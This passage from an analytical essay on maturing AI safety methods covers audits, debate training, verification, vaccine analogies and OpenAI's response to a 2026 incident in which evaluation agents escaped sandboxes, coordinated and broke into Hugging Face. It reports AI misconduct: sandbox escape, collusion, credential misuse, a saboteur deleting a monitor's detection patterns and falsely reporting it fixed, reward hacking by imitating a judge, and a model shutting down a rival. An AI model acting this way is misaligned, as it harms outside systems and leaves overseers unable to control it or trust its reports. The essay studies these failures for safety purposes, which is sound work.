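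The counts probably make the expensive methods look better than they are. Dung and Mai are more critical in their discussion than in their table. They suggest that iterated amplification might also be vulnerable to deception and collusion, and they treat extreme capabilities as a problem for Scientist AI. Researchers have also had fewer chances to find faults in methods that nobody has used on a leading model. They discovered the insecure-code problem by experimenting on widely used models, and Scientist AI may have equally surprising problems that will appear only when someone builds a large version.

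Representation engineering is inexpensive, but Dung and Mai find it vulnerable to only two of the six conditions. They suggest combining it with debate. If the two methods are compatible, the combination would cover nearly all the conditions, though both would still be vulnerable to dangerous lessons from alignment training.

### What recent records show

Shared weaknesses matter less while models are too weak to exploit them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards.

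METR found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can't settle how good the safeguards are. But if METR is right about why the risk is low, the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that the safeguards work, because a model that couldn't have caused one didn't test them.

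Anthropic's assessments have also become less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, the company again rated misalignment risk very low in February 2026, but raised the rating to low in August. In one of the experiments behind the August report, several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

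OpenAI's comparison of behaviour in tests and in real use is more encouraging. Some models often metagame, meaning they think about what a test is for or what the evaluator wants. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This was surprising because people usually worry that models behave better when they know someone is testing them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

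Part of the gap may come from what a model thinks a test measures. For instance, a model might ignore a warning that it thinks is an obstacle in a test of skill, but respect the same warning while working for a customer. Anthropic's break-ins show how this could go wrong, because the models had been told they were in a simulation but were attacking real systems.

OpenAI's comparison is good evidence that something carries over from tests to ordinary work, but it doesn't cover crises. In ordinary work, a model seldom stands to gain a large, lasting advantage by ignoring a warning. OpenAI acknowledges that the most serious failures may be too rare to appear in production, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. It therefore gives auditing agents a lot of compute to search for unusual situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found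 models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling anyone. The searches add cases of situations that rarely arise in ordinary traffic, although a model might still notice that the situation is artificial.

### Each new model as another test

People more optimistic that a good record will carry over reply that progress has been gradual and the failures survivable, so each new model tests the methods under slightly harder conditions. In 2025 Anthropic's "bumpers" essay argued that the field had not yet failed badly at alignment, and predicted that systems able to work as human-level researchers would differ from existing ones mostly in degree. The break-ins of 2026 were more serious than any failure the essay could have cited, but companies survived them and could investigate what had gone wrong.

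Littlewood and Strigini give a way to estimate how much confidence a series of successes justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we start with no opinion about how often it works, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful generations of a model, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The chance that the next ten generations all succeed is 11/21, only slightly better than even. An 8% chance of failure in the next generation is tolerable if the failure would be another embarrassing incident, but not if it would be irreversible.

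Developers know more than this formula assumes, and small steps give them good reason to expect the next model to resemble the last. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can build trust this way if each change is small and each version runs long enough to establish a convincing record of its own. They warn that, even then, strengthening one part of a complicated system can move the strain to another.

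AI companies are finding it harder to meet the second condition. METR also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If the estimate is right, a company that keeps its steps the same size has half as long to observe each model. With the same amount of use per month, n halves and the rule-of-three bound doubles.

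A small increase in capability could also greatly increase what a model can gain by misbehaving. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that some model must be the first with a real chance to take over, however similar it is to the one before. The optimists can answer that real opportunities also vary in size. Bob could serve as mayor and then as governor, both jobs with real power, before anyone gave him control of the army. Models already have smaller opportunities like these, such as access to a company's servers.

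A lot depends on whether a misaligned model would take small opportunities to misbehave or wait for a big one. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did not wait. This supports the optimists, since reckless models reveal their faults while people can still correct them. But developers then train against the recklessness they have seen. A patient model would give them nothing to correct, and its record would look the same as an aligned model's.

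### Whether an unused method does better

A reserve method has to work in the same crisis as a deployed one, on the same unfamiliar models. Because it has never been used (n = 0), the rule of three gives no useful bound on its failure rate. A deployed method's record provides some evidence, even if it carries over badly to a crisis.

Critics of deployed methods sometimes fail to apply the same doubts to reserve methods. The sceptic in the earlier worked example applied a carry-over of 0.3 only to the deployed method, and valued the reserve method at 0.051 and the deployed one at 0.012. If the unfamiliar conditions also reduce the reserve method's maturity factor to 0.3 of what it was, its value falls to 0.015, only about 1.3 times that of the deployed method.

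The sceptic can avoid this only by explaining why the change of conditions would hurt the reserve method less. Debate's supporters can point out that they designed it for models that know more than their judges, and that mathematical results show honest arguers can win under idealised assumptions. Even so, Dung and Mai doubt that people could follow the arguments of a sufficiently advanced AI. Formal verification does not depend on past use. But Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Anyone relying on a proof must therefore still judge how closely the description resembles real conditions, as they would with a test.

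An unused method has one advantage over a used one: nobody has trained models to get past it. If a developer has never used an audit to choose between models, it hasn't favored models that happen to pass, so a pass is stronger evidence than it would be on an audit that has already rejected five versions. This advantage starts to shrink as soon as developers act on the results, and it doesn't prevent other kinds of failure. For example, an unused audit that relies on written reasoning will still fail on a model that no longer writes its reasoning down.

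## How far can a method mature without being deployed?

Researchers can test a method that no company has deployed. They can measure it on stored examples, try it on models with known faults, or run it beside a live product without letting it block anything. If the method is being held in reserve for a crisis, the more of this testing they do beforehand, the less it will lag behind deployed methods when it is needed.

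### Substitutes for deployment

Testing on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with known answers, takes fewer resources than any other substitute for deployment. Benchmarks measure accuracy on those cases and give a rough idea of how much computing a method needs, but they contain only what their makers thought of. Google DeepMind's early probes would have scored well on a benchmark of short prompts, even though they failed on long ones. A fixed test also can't adapt to a method as an attacker would. Anthropic has tried to address this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of transcripts designed to exploit the blind spots of AI monitors, but developers can eventually tune their monitors to those transcripts too.

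Researchers also can't tell how many faults an audit of an ordinary model missed, because nobody knows which hidden faults the model has. They get around this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and checking whether a method finds the fault. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a collection of 56 such models. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. But faults that researchers add in a short extra training run may be easier to find than ones that develop over the whole of training.

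Blind audits test people as well as tools, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model with a secret aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal activity or training data, did not. Anthropic also valued the practical experience its staff gained, which no benchmark would have given them.

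### A blind audit for sabotage

Anthropic audits its models before releasing them, partly to check that they would not sabotage the company's own research. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lightweight version of this audit would catch models that do sabotage research.

The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. They told it to sabotage the company's work, recorded its answers, deleted the instructions and the private reasoning, and trained new models on what was left. This produced three sabotaging models, two from instructions to be subtle and one from instructions to do as much damage as possible. The researchers did not train any of the three to evade an audit. They also included two harmless models.

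An automated agent tested the models, using about 700 starting instructions to generate about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was one and less than 50% confidence that each harmless model was. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model deleted the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed.

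The automated agent on its own exposed only the most destructive saboteur. It had collected clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. The harmless models also misbehaved erratically, so their averages looked much like the saboteurs'. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The automated agent would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

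Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But three saboteurs are too few to estimate how often the audit works, because an audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The test also left out the most worrying kind of model, one that recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over. Treutlein and colleagues want to test that kind next.

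### Silent running, pilots and rehearsals

A company can also run a method silently, feeding it real traffic and recording its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic did this for a month with its newest classifiers. Silent running gives good estimates of how often the method raises false alarms and how much computing it needs, and it exposes faults in the surrounding software. It doesn't show how customers would react to refusals, and attackers don't try to get around a method that isn't blocking them.

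Running a method silently alongside the live product suits monitors much better than training methods. Debate, for example, changes how developers train a model, so they have to train a model that way before they have anything to run alongside the product.

Replaying old conversations is a related technique. OpenAI took about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, although the worst were off by a factor of about ten. Replay on this scale will miss behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Only a company with a popular product has this much data, so outside researchers working on a reserve method would need such a company's help.

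In a small pilot, the method affects some real users. Staff learn to run it, customers complain, and a few attackers may probe it. But by the rule of three, even 10,000 uses without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. Staff probably also watch a pilot more closely than a routine service.

Rehearsals test whether an organisation can use a method at short notice. The team switches everything on as if a crisis had begun, and finds out who lacks access, which parts no longer work together and how long it all takes. Organisations can also rehearse paperwork. Bowman and colleagues produced their sabotage risk report as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later impose. Replaying a recorded incident, as OpenAI has done, makes a rehearsal more realistic, but it can't reproduce the pressure on executives who are losing money every hour a product stays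 offline.

| Substitute | Accuracy | Cost | Fit with existing systems | Staff skill | Resistance to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | On known cases | Roughly | No | No | Very little |
| Models trained to misbehave | On implanted faults | Roughly | No | Some | Some |
| Blind audit | On a few cases | Yes, including staff time | Some | Yes | Only if the models try to hide |
| Silent running | False alarms, but few misses | Yes | Yes | Some | No |
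| Small pilot | Common failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Full rehearsal | Little | Cost of starting up | Yes | Yes | Only with a red team |

### Two text watermarks

Google and OpenAI both developed methods for watermarking AI-written text, but only Google deployed its method, which allows a rare comparison of a deployed method with an undeployed one.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In Google's method, SynthID-Text, a secret key gives each candidate word a score that looks random and depends on the words before it. The model draws candidates in the usual way, and those with higher scores win a series of knockout rounds. In a simplified version with two candidates and scores of 0 or 1, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time if the candidates are different words, compared with half the time for ordinary text. If they are the same word, the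 key has no effect. The average score of watermarked text therefore falls between 0.5 and 0.75, and is lowest for factual answers, where the model has little choice of words. An average of 0.6 is two standard deviations above chance over 100 words and four over 400 words.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) describes how Google sent a random share of live Gemini requests to a watermarked model and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses. The rates differed by 0.02% or less, which was not statistically significant. Google announced the watermark for Gemini in May 2024, released the code that October and presented a detection portal in May 2025.

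OpenAI started work on watermarking earlier. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, described its method publicly in 2022, when the company already had a working prototype. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. OpenAI's tests had found that the watermark did not reduce quality. But in a survey the company commissioned in 2023, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

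OpenAI responded that the method worked well despite local edits but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model rewrite it. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI for help writing in a second language. It was still considering the method while it researched alternatives, and its public work on labelling has since concentrated on images and video. The EU's AI Act has added some pressure by requiring providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, although they may be able to comply without this kind of watermark.

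Live use mostly confirmed what both companies already believed about quality. It did not make Google's watermark hard to remove. According to the company's documentation, translation and thorough rewriting greatly weaken it too. Deployment made a more important difference to trust. OpenAI held back partly because of a customer survey, and no laboratory test could have shown whether customers would really leave. Google's ratings don't fully settle this either, because a user who likes an answer might still object to being identifiable as an AI user. But once Gemini had a watermark, OpenAI's survey question about an unmarked rival became less relevant.

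### Debate in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the newest training experiment on debate. It addresses a common problem in training with an AI judge, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rise while its answers get worse.

Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the model learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, and the solutions did not get worse.

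| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the right answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. The gain in peak accuracy was only two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy lasted as training continued. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when performance has peaked, so they can't stop training there.

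The experiment also revealed faults that matter for maturity. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. The team thinks that players in debate training will learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Debate also took more training steps, because half of each batch went to the critic and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

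People have different weaknesses as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific topics in front of human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while listening to a single adviser didn't help. The judges were choosing between two statements, so even after the debate they did only somewhat better than chance. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

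A simpler form of debate may be enough for some jobs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped on three of five pairs of models, in coding and logic problems. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A company could adopt this much more easily than full debate training. If it did, skeptics of deployed methods would probably say that the simpler part had again displaced the ambitious one, since nobody knows whether a single critique would be enough for models far more capable than their judges.

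Debate is on the laboratory-test rung. A major company has used it to train a capable model, which is closer to real use than earlier toy experiments, but the model was not meant for release and a program could check the answers to its tasks. The theory is still changing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another set of rules, following earlier work on dishonest arguments too tangled for anyone to find the flaw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, still lists better debate protocols as a research frontier and warns that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems.

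### Formal verification in 2026

Formal verification has a better-organised testing programme than debate. Every year, teams compete to prove properties of neural networks on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that 8 teams took part that year. In 2026 there were 11. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or about 94%, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

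The networks were small, though. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), whereas large language models have hundreds of billions or more. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are particularly hard to verify. For the competition's test of transformers that classify images, designers had cut the networks to two or three layers, leaving at most 76,000 parameters. These networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. For each image, a program had 100 seconds to prove that tiny changes to the pixels could not change the answer.

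*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar technique to a real but old language model, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that small changes to the numbers representing a text would not change the predicted next word. It succeeded on 40% of 50 samples at its main test setting. An earlier version certified 54%, but some of its certificates were wrong, so the researchers widened the safety margin.

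Neural network verification is hard to scale. Exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case, and memory is also a limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) halved the peak memory per processor by splitting a simple network across two processors, but the same technique gave much looser bounds on deeper networks. Text inputs are too numerous to check one by one. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs inputs whose structure a proof can exploit.

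Even a fast verifier would not solve the problem of writing a specification for a language model's behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that current methods are neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems.

Proofs about the ordinary software around a model are more promising. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for building AI agents, lets through only the actions that a written policy allows. The policy could cover deleting files or sending data out, but not lying. The proof assumes nothing about the AI, which may request any action the software recognises, in any order. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first such proof for any agent framework. It assumes that the agent can affect the world only through this software, so it doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or the sandbox, which are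 the kind that escaping agents look for.

AI may also make proofs much easier to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that formal verification used to be extremely laborious and that few engineers could use it, but expects coding agents to change this. The 2026 competition provides some evidence. Two people built Vibecheck with Claude Code in two months, and it came second with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. Reserve methods can therefore mature quickly without being deployed, if general progress in AI provides the labour.

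The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed course in a similar direction. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the original 2024 aim, which included building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA planned to award £18 million to a non-profit for the machine learning this would need (*Safeguarded AI*). Up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals, but the agency called off the selection. The programme's director said in ARIA (2025) that its mathematical tools would now serve wider uses, including the verification of software and hardware.

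Verification has reached laboratory testing for small networks and simple agent software, but it has barely progressed beyond written proposals for the behaviour of frontier language models.

### Ebola and mRNA vaccines

Vaccines offer a comparison from outside AI, because researchers often develop them for diseases that have not yet caused a large outbreak. In 2005 Jones, Feldmann and colleagues reported in *Live attenuated recombinant vaccine protects nonhuman primates against Ebola and Marburg viruses* that a single injection had completely protected macaques. The vaccine, rVSV-ZEBOV, is a harmless livestock virus modified to carry an Ebola protein. Nobody ran a human trial for the next nine years, although a laboratory worker in Hamburg received a dose in 2009 after a needle accident.

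When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, Canada already had vials of a vaccine in storage, but doctors still had to find a safe dose. In one trial in Geneva, 11 of 51 volunteers developed joint inflammation, and the researchers paused vaccination for several weeks. The main effectiveness trial began in Guinea in March 2015, after about 25,000 of the epidemic's 28,600 cases had occurred.

In the Guinea trial, whenever someone fell ill with Ebola, the team identified that person's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then randomly assigned the whole group, or ring, to be vaccinated either immediately or after three weeks. Henao-Restrepo and colleagues (2017) reported that nobody in the rings vaccinated immediately developed Ebola ten or more days after assignment, compared with 16 people in the delayed rings. The vaccine was extremely effective, but the trial was almost too late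 to measure this. Another trial, in Sierra Leone, enrolled more than 8,000 health workers but could not measure effectiveness because none of them caught the disease.

No regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for people before 2020, but companies had tested several. CureVac began a human trial of a rabies vaccine in 2013, and Moderna began testing influenza vaccines in people in 2015. These trials provided experience with doses, side effects and manufacturing that developers could apply to a new virus.

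| | rVSV Ebola vaccine | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beforehand | Protected monkeys | Human trials of mRNA vaccines for other diseases |
| Start of the emergency | March 2014 (outbreak reported) | January 2020 (virus genome published) |
| First human trial | October 2014 | March 2020 |
| First result on effectiveness | July 2015 | November 2020 |
| First approval | November 2019 | December 2020 (emergency use) |

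In Moderna's main trial of about 30,000 volunteers, 11 people in the vaccinated group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 185 in the placebo group, which is an effectiveness of 94%.

The Ebola vaccine took over nine months to go from the first human dose to the first result on effectiveness, and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took eight. Moderna gained most of its lead before human trials, designing a new vaccine and giving it to a volunteer in about two months, while the Ebola vaccine, which already existed, took almost seven. Earlier human trials of the technology were only part of the reason. The world was slow to recognise the Ebola emergency, which the World Health Organization did not declare until August 2014, and the first volunteer received a dose about two months later. The COVID-19 vaccines also had far more funding, and so many people were catching the disease that trials produced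 results quickly.

The mRNA case is still encouraging for reserve methods. Small trials, without routine use, were enough preparation for the technology to work at enormous scale within a year. Small trials don't guarantee success, though. CureVac had tested mRNA vaccines in people before Moderna did, but its first COVID-19 vaccine was only 48% effective in its main trial, and the company withdrew it.

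For a safety method, the equivalent of the missing Ebola trial would be a trial on a real system, which is the next stage after the one debate has reached. A company could train a small model with debate and give it to a limited number of users. This would cost far less than adopting debate for every model, and it would reveal, before an emergency, the faults that appear only with real users.

### What waiting costs

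Organisations that skip this step often face delays and higher costs later, and in a crisis the delays would matter more. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, compared weapons programmes that began development with mature and immature technology. Research and development costs had grown by an average of 4.8% in the programmes with mature technology and 34.9% in those with immature technology. Part of the gap may have another cause, because programmes that need new technology are probably more ambitious in other ways.

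People can also lose their skill with a method after they have learned it. Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). When orders fell in the mid-1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft went up again, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Benkard estimated that the company kept about 61% of its experience from one year to the next. At that rate, a team that stopped work would have about 23% of its experience left after three years.

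Software teams may forget more slowly if most of what they learn stays behind when people leave, as it did in the study of a car plant. But keeping that knowledge depends on someone keeping records. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the US nuclear weapons agency had trouble making Fogbank, a material for refurbished warheads. The agency had made it in the 1980s but kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

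AI safety methods have the added problem that the systems they work on keep changing. Engineers have to train a new probe for each new model, and a debate set-up that works with one judge may need new word limits for another. A method that passed a pilot three years ago might therefore fail even if its code and team were unchanged. A company could guard against this by repeating a small trial on each new generation of models, while the people who built the method are still there to repair it.

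## What organisations reach for in a crisis

Even a well-prepared reserve method helps in a crisis only if somebody chooses to use it. OpenAI's response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing to a real test of how an AI company makes that choice.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. It kept them in sandboxes and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models at their most capable. The agents got out onto the internet, looked for answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that, by METR's count, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages, and 700 took part in the attack.

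OpenAI's security staff noticed something wrong on 19 July, about eight days after the agents first got credentials out of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the incident fits the stricter definition of that term.

There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the right evaluation. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

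### What OpenAI did

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then resumed this work one workload at a time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

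Meanwhile, engineers strengthened the isolation. Risky code now had to run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls, so an agent that broke through one layer would still face another.

Monitoring was the largest running cost. Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents and of many large training runs, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the stronger Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. Activation probes, the first layer of monitoring, check every token. Staff on call are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

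OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. A company that monitored a quarter of its inference at the 20% rate would use 5% more inference compute overall.

In September OpenAI turned to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power.

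By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had concluded that sandboxes alone could not contain its strongest models. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI had rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without live internet access. It had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

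### Did the new monitoring work?

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

This is encouraging but easy to overrate. The Spanish-language site Diario TI points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. If the monitors in the replay had the same improvements, the replay partly tested them on cases used to improve them. Alerts also help only if somebody acts on them. The June alert led staff to the right place, but they let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter as much as the probes.

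A breach on 20 September was a better test of the monitors, because nobody had designed them for it. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the internet. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days.

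Eighteen minutes is a large improvement on eight days, although the September model had only limited internet access and was perhaps easier to catch early. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a run of successes, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of catching the next such breach at 2/3. The isolation also failed again, two months after OpenAI began to strengthen it.

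### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic took similar steps in November without an immediate emergency. It delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more staff to safety work. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The first stage of training will now start in January. The first employees to move came mostly from the teams that build and run Anthropic's models, and the later group includes some senior technical leaders.

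Mathur adds that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic will also try out a rule that, for 14 days after training, a new model that advances the frontier may not help with research on more capable successors. The rule exempts safety and security research once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

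Six weeks is a significant delay in a business where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei said it would last longer if safety progress by January was not good enough. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though other news in the essay or the market could explain the rise.

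Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision, so the decision is weaker evidence of what companies do in a crisis than OpenAI's response is. But Claude models had also broken into outside systems that year, and Amodei had been calling for an industry slowdown since September.

### Old methods and new ones

Most of these measures had a history:

| Measure | Before July 2026 | What changed |
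|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | In OpenAI's written policy, but without precedent there | Two weeks in the summer, 11 days after the September breach |
| Isolation | In use at OpenAI | More layers, and fewer shared services |
| Reasoning monitors | In use on part of OpenAI's internal work | Required for nearly all tool use by its strongest models |
| Activation probes | In development for products at Google and Anthropic | First layer of OpenAI's monitoring |
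| Alignment training | In use at OpenAI | More stages of training, with new exercises |
| Safety cases | Standard in some other industries | Early guidelines at OpenAI |
| Training without live internet | In force for some OpenAI runs | General rule for frontier training |
| Central stop control | Familiar from industrial machinery | New tool at OpenAI |
| 14-day wait before a model helps build successors | New | Experiment at Anthropic |

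OpenAI had been monitoring its coding agents since at least March, when *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that read the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session. The replay also had a precedent. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role in the break-in, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which described an earlier incident. A model built for long tasks had misbehaved in unexpected ways during internal use. OpenAI paused access to it, added monitoring of whole sessions, and replayed earlier sessions to check that the new safeguards caught more of the misbehaviour, steps it repeated a month later on a far larger scale.

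The alignment training also uses an old method, reinforcement learning with a grader. OpenAI is writing new exercises that reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting instructions from unknown agents. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the effort as increasing "the coverage of existing techniques" and mentions that many of its methods were in development well before the incident.

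No company responded to the warning shot by adopting debate, formal verification of a model's behaviour or any other costly, undeployed alignment method. The closest to an exception came in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire will work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment. This could make a fairly ambitious kind of interpretability a regular part of training a frontier model for the first time. For now it is a trial, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also linked the wider programme, which includes METR, Apollo Research and the evaluator Transluce, to a promise it had made under an agreement with the White House.

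### Other explanations for OpenAI's choices

OpenAI may have chosen the measures on this list because they were familiar, or because it had a containment problem and they were the right tools to fix it. Its own experiments support the second explanation. When it gave the models the instructions and software that its customers' versions run with, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same evaluation fell more than 100-fold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI already offered to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI's existing safeguards would probably have stopped the attack, so it had good reason to extend them and little reason to redesign its training.

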